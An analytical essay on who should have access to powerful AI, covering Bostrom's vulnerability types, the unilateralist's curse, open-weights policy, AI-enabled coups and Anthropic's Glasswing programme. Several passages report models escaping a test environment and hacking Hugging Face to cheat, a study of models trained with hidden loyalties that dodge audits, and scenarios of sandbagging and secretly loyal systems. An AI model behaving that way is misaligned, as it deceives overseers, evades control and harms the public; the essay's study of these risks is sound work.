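The vulnerability most relevant to wide access is Bostrom's Type-1, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause devastation. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it is more destructive, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if they could use that year to make a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably end within a few years. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

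Bostrom estimates that persuading half of these people to change their minds would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, and so how many willing users it would take to devastate civilisation. The number could be one, a thousand or a million, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing users reduces it by only about a third of one power of ten. If the uncertainty covers three powers of ten, that removes about 10% of the risk, and if it covers six, about 5%.

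The same reasoning applies to restricting access. Cutting the number of people who have a technology from 500,000 to 5,000 lowers the number of willing users among them by two powers of ten, which would remove between a third and two-thirds of the risk. Halving the number with access would barely reduce the risk. This is more pessimistic than the simple formula, in which half as many holders means about half the risk, because Bostrom is considering a population so large that half of the dangerous people would usually still be enough.

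Bostrom thinks restricting access works well when a technology needs something scarce, but he does not regard it as a general solution, because it fails when the ingredients are already everywhere. When a technology is new and difficult, perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Screening them could protect everyone for a few years while others prepare.

Some ingredients of AI are easier to restrict than others. Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium, because few factories can make them and officials can trace them. Published weights are more like glass and batteries, which are widely available and hard to control. The case for restricting AI is therefore strongest before a model's weights are published, and for models that need many chips to run.

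Bostrom argues that only extremely effective policing could protect civilisation from the worst technologies. He illustrates this with a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones whose output AI checks for suspicious activity. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. Critics often take this as a proposal. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, objected that Bostrom says mass surveillance would be necessary only if a certain kind of technology exists, such as one that lets a single malicious person start a pandemic that kills billions.

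Some of Bostrom's other vulnerabilities would remain even if very few actors had the technology. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. For example, if submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, two nuclear superpowers might each conclude that they had to strike first. A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger that even careful, well-coordinated people fail to notice. A misaligned AI that passes all its tests would be similar, and it could be built even if only one laboratory in the world were developing AI.

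### When well-meaning holders disagree

Holders can also cause a disaster while trying to do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants to act only if the action would benefit the world, but estimates the benefit with some error. If the action is harmful, most members will see this and hold back, but anyone who overestimates the benefit enough will go ahead, and the others can't prevent the harm.

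Suppose several unselfish AI developers each have a dangerous model and must decide whether to publish its weights. The true value of publishing is −1, and each developer's estimate is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. If p now stands for that chance, the probability that at least one of N developers makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as before. This probability is about 50% for four developers, 58% for five and 97% for twenty.

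Bostrom and colleagues give a real example in which one group that disagreed with the rest was enough to make a secret public. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed the secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of the group can share their evidence, vote, or follow an existing institution's rules. If they can't communicate, each can require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of their model, where the average proposal is neither good nor bad, the best threshold rises from zero for someone alone to 0.54 with two members and 1 with four. If a developer knows that many others could publish but none has, it should take their restraint as evidence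 that it may be mistaken.

Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge a serious objection, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, but most of the officials with access to them would probably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case against the idea of the curse mainly on this point. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good.

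The unilateralist's curse is worse when others can't reverse the action, so the historical record is less reassuring for AI than for dissent in general. Societies could usually reject a maverick's idea if it turned out badly, but nobody can take back a published model.

### What Bostrom concluded about openness in AI

A year after the paper on the curse, Bostrom examined whether AI developers should share their work in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He mostly discussed publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, and his conclusions differed by period. He expected openness to do more good than harm in the short and medium term, because more people could use existing techniques and most uses of AI are beneficial.

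Bostrom's main long-term concern was that openness would leave developers more closely matched as they approached superintelligence. If making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise finished, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and still finish first. A developer with a month's lead would lose first place by doing it, perhaps to someone like Alexander's Dr. Amoral. A lead matters in the same way if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will proceed without adequate safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

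Bostrom granted that openness makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise advanced AI, as OpenAI's founders had hoped. But openness also makes the world less likely to be able to coordinate at the highest level, which he thought could be catastrophic if some future technology favours attackers. For example, if engineering a destructive microorganism became cheap while protection stayed expensive, someone among many independent actors would eventually release one. He judged these political effects negative on balance for humanity's long-term survival, but called all his conclusions tentative.

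Bostrom also doubted that many AI systems would keep one another in check, since competition among humans did little to protect other hominid species. Openness might even make the systems more alike, because more developers would start from the same code and could copy the same flaw. If having many AIs did help, he added, a single developer might be better able to build a balanced set of them.

Bostrom's recommendations therefore depend on what developers share. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else, and he generally favoured openness about goals and governance. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify a race. With code and algorithms, a developer might do best to share early and stop later. But the public can't rely on a promise to share if the developer can withdraw it just when sharing matters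 most. OpenAI more or less shared its work early and stopped later, and its early openness gave the public no lasting claim to its best models.

The conclusion about pausing is more persuasive than the one about monopoly because it requires little knowledge of future politics. A developer with a short lead has less time to stop and test. Whether losing that time is worse than letting a small group dominate depends on who the group would be, which Bostrom could not know in 2017.

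### Amodei's position on open weights

The dispute over Kimi K3 made these arguments a policy question. Reports in July 2026 suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dario Amodei published Anthropic's position on 27 July, three days after the open letter in favour of open weights, partly to answer claims that the company wanted a ban.

He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called them a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He argued that open weights are irrelevant to this threat because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

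His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will be seriously misaligned. He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk of this, for much the same reasons as AISI: safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". But he argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about this risk, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

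Amodei supports three measures instead:

- The US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and other ways around the controls.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should pass mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

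The testing requirement would also remedy the unilateralist's curse, because a developer could no longer release a dangerous model just by being the most optimistic about it. But Amodei added that testing would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part. He thought China might agree, since it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

Amodei agreed with much of the open letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. He rejected what he took to be its claim that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers", and thought the opposite at least as likely. His main example was biology, where he feared that an attack could be prepared quickly while a defence could take years. In terms of the formula, he doubted that c would rise fast enough to make up for the rise in n.

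Microsoft and the letter's other signatories made a weaker claim, that open models could "broaden defensive capability". That could be true even if attackers gained more. But the signatories used it to argue against restrictions, and that argument works only if defenders gain at least as much as attackers. Amodei wanted to settle the matter by testing each model. Tests can show what a model enables an attacker to do, but they reveal less about how quickly hospitals and software firms would use it to protect themselves.

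Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because free alternatives compete with its closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* put the company's valuation at $965 billion in May 2026 and noted that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model and accused it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

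Anthropic's commercial interest is clearest in the proposal on distillation, which would make Claude harder for cheaper rivals to copy. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, but it could bear the cost more easily than a small competitor could. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considered this objection in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It thought the right answer was to exempt less capable models, but that AI laboratories should not set the threshold by themselves. Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models counts somewhat in his favour, since he acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

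### What restriction cannot stop

Critics of restriction reply that capability spreads anyway. Mishcon de Reya argued that this always happens because theft gets easier, open alternatives improve, and states obtain what they want. In its view, closed weights may delay the spread but do not change the long-term outcome. The firm prefers the approach used in cryptography, where engineers assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and design systems that stay secure anyway.

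Bostrom largely agrees about leaks and called censorship a stopgap at best. But he argued that timing matters even if every technology arrives eventually, because a defence can prevent an attack if it is ready first. Open-weight models are six or seven months behind at hacking. That is enough time to repair a good deal of software, but far too little to develop and distribute protection against a new disease. Leaks therefore weaken the case for restriction without defeating it, and the extent depends on how long the defence takes to build.

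A related complaint is that responsible people obey restrictions that dangerous people ignore. Nvidia made this point in a blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), arguing that defenders who cannot run and adapt advanced AI on their own machines are slowest to respond "at exactly the moment speed matters most".

An incident that month gave the complaint some support. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals turned down. The models escaped from the test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to cheat on the test. According to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. The attack came from closed models at one of the few companies that supporters of restriction would trust with them. Hugging Face's defenders had weaker tools, because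 the commercial models they were using restricted the skills they needed.

Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in despite its weaker tools. The incident is evidence that p is above zero even for leading laboratories and that defenders need exceptions from the usual safeguards, but it does not show that everyone should have the same tools.

Mishcon de Reya also acknowledged that withholding weights makes attacks more expensive for less capable attackers, even if it does little against anyone who can train or steal a model. This concession matters because most members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual could not train a frontier model or steal one from a well-guarded laboratory. Restriction does little about the few hostile states that could, but it might stop the thousands of individuals who make n large.

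The hardest objection to restriction is that a model restricted in one country may be released in another. Bostrom and colleagues anticipated this in their paper on the unilateralist's curse. If everyone defers to national law, the same problem arises between countries, because the country most optimistic about an action is the most likely to allow it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, could release Kimi K3 whatever American officials thought of it.

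The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American companies were already using Chinese open-weight models widely by November 2026, often in ways that were hard to track. It described the models' release as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent. It also found that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, the two countries' policies are linked, and limits on distillation might delay the next Chinese release, but they would not affect models that are already public.

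The US government's measures have mostly concerned who uses Chinese models in America. In October it barred civilian government agencies from using DeepSeek's products, as Zhang (2026) reported in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*. In November officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. These steps may protect American data or reduce dependence on China, but they don't change the number of potential attackers.

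China may not stay permissive about open-weight models. In July, Xi Jinping called for countries to encourage open source, but in the same speech he also demanded security and "controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance these goals. A model that helps anyone make a biological weapon would threaten Chinese cities as much as American ones, which is why Amodei thinks limited cooperation is possible. An agreement might keep later models from becoming public, but it would have to include every country able to build them, since any country that refused could still publish the weights.

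## The case against concentrated control: a small group could seize power

Restricting AI keeps it from most of the people who would misuse it, but the few who still have it could misuse it too. A company head or a president whose AI systems nobody else can match might use them to take over a country. Some people who take the risk of AI takeover seriously are even more afraid of humans using AI to seize power.

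Better alignment would not stop an aspiring dictator from ordering AI to help with a coup, and it might even encourage an attempt. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that power-seekers may hesitate to use AI that could turn on them.

Many people already seek power, though nobody knows whether advanced AI systems will. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) reports that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and describes how AI could help someone carry one out. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper, discussed an estimated 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. That figure is a judgement, since no AI-enabled coup has happened yet.

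Fear of an AI takeover could also lead people to concentrate power. Sam Altman made this argument in an August 2026 podcast interview, which Wheatley (2026) reported on in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*. Altman worried about AI escaping human control, but thought that people frightened of this might "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". He also worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say.

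Wheatley and TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* both took this as a reference to Dario Amodei, though neither quotes Altman naming him. In September Altman described the same two dangers, loss of control and concentrated power, as "two ways AI progress could go very badly" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). He also welcomed a federal safety framework (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*), so he evidently does not object to all government oversight.

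Altman has an obvious interest in giving this warning because OpenAI competes with Anthropic. He had similar worries about Google in 2015, when Google led in AI. His warning is therefore weak evidence that the danger is large, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

### Replacing the people a ruler needs

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, considers AI that surpasses top human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. Its argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to enforce their orders, civil servants to carry out their policies, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both. Any of these people can refuse, strike or warn the public. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson gave the example of a military regime in Ghana that handed back power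 because so much of society was unhappy with its rule.

Enough AI workers would end this dependence. A president whose robot soldiers and AI officials obeyed nobody else would not need to win people over. Strikes would achieve little because machines could do the strikers' jobs. Even the humans who had helped with the coup would become replaceable. Davidson told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a country would no longer need healthy, empowered citizens to compete with other countries. That would remove one practical reason for governments to treat citizens well.

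Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be unquestioningly loyal to leaders by default, because many people would push for systems that obey the law. But leaders could use their legitimate authority to demand obedience, especially during a war, when armies are in a hurry. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, and the robots then carry out some illegal orders.

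A usurper wouldn't need the whole army. Forethought points out that a few battalions, or fewer, have been enough for past coups. In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba. Sixty troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

Davidson explained this on AXRP using an idea from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their own colleagues, so most will side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and some important buildings, announce that the army supports them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. Soldiers who dislike the new regime obey it anyway because they think everyone else will. By the same logic, Davidson thought one person could take over an automated army if only a tenth of its machines were secretly loyal to that person and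 the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

The historical cases are less alarming than they first appear. None of the three countries was a mature democracy. Gabon's army had only about 600 men at the time, so 150 plotters were a sizeable force. Their coup lasted only two days before French paratroopers put M'Ba back in office. The plotters had met almost no resistance inside Gabon, but they could not intimidate a stronger foreign army.

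### Loyalties that tests may miss

Most armies would reject robots that openly served one person, so Forethought also considers secret loyalties. A secretly loyal AI system, like a human spy, appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. A chief executive who had replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation could do the same to the next until the company's technology was running a country's weapons, and no other human would have to know. An army's inspections might come too late, because the AI systems that helped build the weapons would already be working to get those weapons through inspection.

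Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that deception by AI systems was still basic and easy to discover. A later experiment showed that a simple secret loyalty can be hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three small open-weight models to encourage political violence when a user's extreme views would benefit one particular politician, and to act as ordinary assistants otherwise. The models encouraged violence in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, but almost never did so for a different politician or for a user without such views.

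Lamerton and Roger then looked for the loyalty without examining the models' internals or training data. They tried five standard methods, such as questioning the models directly or writing the start of an answer for them to finish. None revealed anything unless the tester already knew which politician the model favoured, and even then the best success rate was 17%. Checking the training data worked much better. An AI monitor found harmful examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms.

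This supports Forethought's advice to give auditors full access to training data. But a chief executive who had planted a loyalty in a model might control which data the auditors saw. The experiment also tested much less than a coup would require, since these models only encouraged users and did not have to hide a plan through several generations of AI.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a related case in which a deployed frontier model regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Observers caught the pattern, but someone who wanted to hide a loyalty would make it much less obvious.

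### Planning and hacking that nobody else can match

A small group could also seize power without military machines loyal to it if it had AI abilities that everyone else lacked. Forethought expects the number of frontier developers to shrink as training costs rise, as governments merge projects, or as the first company to automate AI research pulls ahead.

Access could narrow inside each company too. Many AI researchers need the strongest models for their work, but once AI does that work, a chief executive could restrict access to themselves and a few colleagues. This group might then conceal what the models can do, for example by telling a model to do badly on tests.

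With such an advantage, the group could use millions of AI advisers to design election campaigns, identify useful allies and find loopholes in constitutional limits. It could hack automated weapons and turn them on the government, which would be easier if one developer's AI had designed most of the country's weapons, because those weapons might share the same flaws. Or the group could have robots design and build new weapons in secret, whereas building a private army normally takes so many people and so much time that somebody notices.

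In another of Forethought's scenarios, the plotters don't need autonomous weapons. Most officers rely on the same AI system for military advice, and a few senior officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The system serves the same purpose as Singh's radio station, except that the officers already trust it for advice.

### A president, a company or an insider

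A head of state already commands the army and can openly ask for machines that obey. Davidson said on AXRP that under current US law it might be completely legal to program military robots simply to follow the president's orders. An elected leader can also weaken the courts and the legislature gradually, as Davidson said happened in Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy to authoritarian rule. Cheap AI labour would let such a leader watch far more people and use rarely enforced laws against opponents.

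A company has no authority over soldiers, so to seize power it would have to make the state depend on it or build a stronger force. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, describes both possibilities on the blog Planned Obsolescence. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company's lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in ability. Police and soldiers might then need the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI. If that AI obeyed the company's chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, it would be as if foreign double agents were running the government. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

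Alexander's reply to OpenAI's founders also applies here. Officials would probably step in before a company got that far, unless progress was too fast or too secret for them to recognise the danger in time.

An insider could act against the company as well as the state. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on the sabotage of AI systems, warns that executives "may face unprecedented temptation or pressure" to subvert powerful systems when capabilities suddenly jump. Other employees also have access and detailed knowledge, though severe legal penalties may deter some.

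Safeguards that stop one group from seizing power can make it easier for another group to do so. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which would make it harder for a company to seize power but might make it easier for officials.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic each objected to the other's control over a model. Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on using it for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk (Dwarkesh Podcast, *I’m glad the Anthropic fight is happening now*, 2026).

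The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Gruber (2026), compared the situation to a private company inventing nuclear weapons and trying to dictate terms to the US military. He wrote that the government would have every incentive to destroy such a company. *Questioning Power*, an essay on the dispute, contrasts this with the view of policy analyst Dean Ball. Ball accepted that the government had a point in principle but argued that it could have cancelled the contract or written narrower purchasing rules. Instead, it chose a label previously reserved for companies like China's Huawei.

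In September a divided federal appeals court upheld the designation, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A California court had already ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Both sides had a reasonable worry. An army should not rely on software that its supplier could turn against it, and citizens have reason to want someone able to refuse a government that asks for tools of mass surveillance. But one company's refusal gives them little protection if the government can punish the company and buy from a more willing rival. With several suppliers, the state depends less on any one of them but can more easily find one that will agree.

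### Sharing capability without publishing weights

Forethought's main remedy is to give several institutions AI of comparable ability so that they can check one another. For example, a legislature could examine how the executive uses AI, or an army could compare advice from three suppliers. Neither requires open weights, which criminals could also download. Forethought recommends different levels of access for different AI abilities.

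| Ability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategy, persuasion and general office work | The public where possible; otherwise company boards, many employees, auditors, legislators from several parties, allied governments, journalists and academics |
| Hacking | First the AI developers, armed forces and oversight bodies that need to secure their systems, then others |
| Weapons research | Only projects that both the executive and the legislature supervise |
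| AI research | Several teams inside each company, plus outside auditors and testing bodies |

Publishing weights would be a poor substitute, since it would do little against an insider with a stronger unreleased model.

Forethought also proposes limits on what anyone can do with these systems. It says AI should follow the law and refuse to help people evade a company's security or plant secret loyalties. Armies should buy from several suppliers that use AI from different developers, since ten manufacturers relying on one developer's AI could all pass on the same secret loyalty. No individual should command enough autonomous weapons for a coup, and the weapons should have an off-switch that humans control. Forethought more tentatively suggests banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. Companies should record how even senior executives use AI, and independent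 auditors should search for secret loyalties.

It is hard to make AI follow the law, because in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about what the law requires. If the AI defers to the president or to a committee of judges, whoever it defers to can stage a coup. If it decides for itself, someone may exploit a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously. Forethought has no general solution and recommends testing AI systems on as many strange cases as possible.

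A leader might also remove the safeguards before attempting a coup. Forethought replies that some safeguards, such as contract terms, can't be changed without another party's consent. It also thinks many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came up.

### What would stop a coup now

Coups and most of the hacking that might assist them are illegal, but some of the preparations may not be. Forethought noted in 2025 that planting a secret loyalty in an AI system might be legal, and that companies did not have to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. Even a good law would fail if the people or machines enforcing it obeyed whoever was seizing power.

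The best reason to doubt that a military coup is near in a country like the United States is that the enforcers are still human. Davidson said that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution, strongly opposed to breaking the law, and confident that their colleagues feel the same. Soldiers' expectations of one another, which have let a few battalions seize power elsewhere, would therefore work against plotters in the United States.

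Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, but this protection will weaken if machines replace them, and Forethought expects military competition to push armies to do so. However, an army is unlikely to replace most of its soldiers overnight, so legislators should have time to set rules first. Soldiers who would refuse illegal orders are less help against an elected leader who removes limits gradually and may never need to give one.

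Rival AI companies would have a strong motive to expose a competitor's plot and the skill to examine its models. But they can test only what the competitor sells or shows them, so they could miss a secret loyalty in an unreleased model. Their testing would be more useful if independent auditors could also look inside each company.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that power might stay spread out without special measures. AI may not speed up its own development much, in which case no company would get far ahead. Voters, journalists and current officials would also fight to keep their influence if they could tell what was happening.

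### Whether evenly matched companies would have time for safety

Keeping several companies equally capable would stop any one of them from dominating, but it would also deliberately create the short leads that worried Bostrom. Cotra acknowledges that a tighter race leaves less slack for alignment work.

Keeping AI companies at similar levels of capability could reduce safety testing, depending on how governments do it. If they help the trailing company catch up, the leader loses time it could have spent on tests. If they also make every company pass the same tests before continuing, no company gains an advantage by skipping them. Some measures reduce the risks of both misalignment and a seizure of power. For example, an audit for hidden goals might reveal either a misaligned system or a secretly loyal one. 80,000 Hours argues that a contest for sole control could make developers more reckless,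 because the losers would have so much at stake. In its analysis of a single Western project, Forethought accepts that centralisation could reduce racing and improve security, but would avoid it unless other risks made it necessary.

Cotra doubts that anyone could keep companies exactly equal in AI capability, and is more interested in two other rules. Companies would have to sell outsiders any model they use internally, and train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A third party would verify compliance with both rules.

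The first rule would stop a company from keeping a decisive advantage to itself, but if sales were unrestricted, it would also give any buyer access to the models' most dangerous abilities. Forethought recommends limiting sales of dangerous abilities to trusted institutions, which would reduce that problem. But someone would have to choose the institutions, and a government planning a coup would exclude the legislators and auditors most likely to stop it.

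## The case for giving defenders access first

Under defenders-first access, a developer gives a new capability to the people who protect systems before releasing it generally, so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Forethought's proposal to give armed forces and oversight bodies hacking tools before anyone else is one version of this policy. Supporters of the policy agree with advocates of openness that dangerous capabilities will spread, and with advocates of restriction that releasing them immediately is reckless.

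### Why the largest developers usually meet a danger first

Giving defenders access first only works if there is a delay before others can develop the same capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why there usually is one. Training a model gets cheaper over time because newer chips do more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

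Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that computation per dollar doubled about every two years, while the computation needed for image classification halved every nine months. Together, those rates would halve the cost of reaching a given ability about every six and a half months. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost a little over $2 million three years later, and many more organisations could afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect.

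But a company that still has $100 million to spend can now get about 45 times as much for it. This is the performance effect, and it keeps the biggest spenders ahead while everyone else catches up to their earlier level. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new ability first, including the dangerous ones.

There are exceptions. If models beyond a certain level are no more useful for a task, the followers eventually catch up. Some dangerous abilities may never need much computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3, and similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon. A developer may also fail to notice what its model can do until the public has it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the interval ends immediately.

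Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. Leading developers could use their stronger models for defence, for instance to detect cyberattacks. But a stronger model isn't always enough, since even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

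### Adaptation buffers and resilience

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts much of the case for restriction, including that enough dangerous people exist to make attempts certain and that one success could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that governments should try indefinitely to keep such models from spreading.

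Toner's reason is that a model with a given level of ability costs less to build every year. A government can watch the most advanced models by monitoring the few computing clusters large enough to train them. But to stop novices from getting help with smallpox, it has to control every model above a certain level, and eventually such models will run on a laptop. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

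Toner suggests that developers lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, which she supports for a limited time, and that researchers lengthen it by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier. In her account, the buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

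Many of the preparations she has in mind don't involve AI. Companies that make DNA to order could screen customers' requests, and governments could stockpile protective equipment or plan how to recover from a large cyberattack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already made a similar case for adaptation as a complement to limits on models.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, applied this reasoning to hacking in 2025 under the name "differential access". It proposed that developers promote access to low-risk tools, manage access to riskier ones, and by default deny access to the most dangerous ones. Defenders would have priority at all three levels.

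The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for resilience instead of nonproliferation, partly because limiting advanced AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would put most defences outside the model. For example, a request to write a marketing email doesn't show whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email provider can check the message's links and origin for signs of fraud.

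The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and even military confrontation, although bombs require a scarce material and published model weights do not.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing, the best-documented trial of defenders-first access, on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public, because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. AISI found that the model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended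 company network.

OpenLink Software (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners of Anthropic's Glasswing programme. Glasswing had about 50 partners by May, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that it later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its scheme for vetted security professionals and created three tiers of access.

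The model found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

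Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is free for anyone to use and often maintained by volunteers. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

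The repairs took much longer. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the about 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic noted that many of the reports were recent and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it conceded that it was adding work to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem", and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

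Between late May and late November, the number of reported flaws of all severities with no confirmed fix tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500, even though the share fixed doubled from 6% to 12%. The Cloud Security Alliance gives 97 fixes out of 1,596 reported flaws on 22 May. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) relayed a tally in late November of 629 out of 5,087.

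VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings on 2 November and marked only 217 (0.6%) as fixed. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, called this a "staggering failure". The 0.6% figure is misleading because the total includes possible flaws that nobody has checked or reported to a maintainer. The ledger probably also misses some fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. The 12% figure is a better measure of how fast maintainers fix the flaws they know about.

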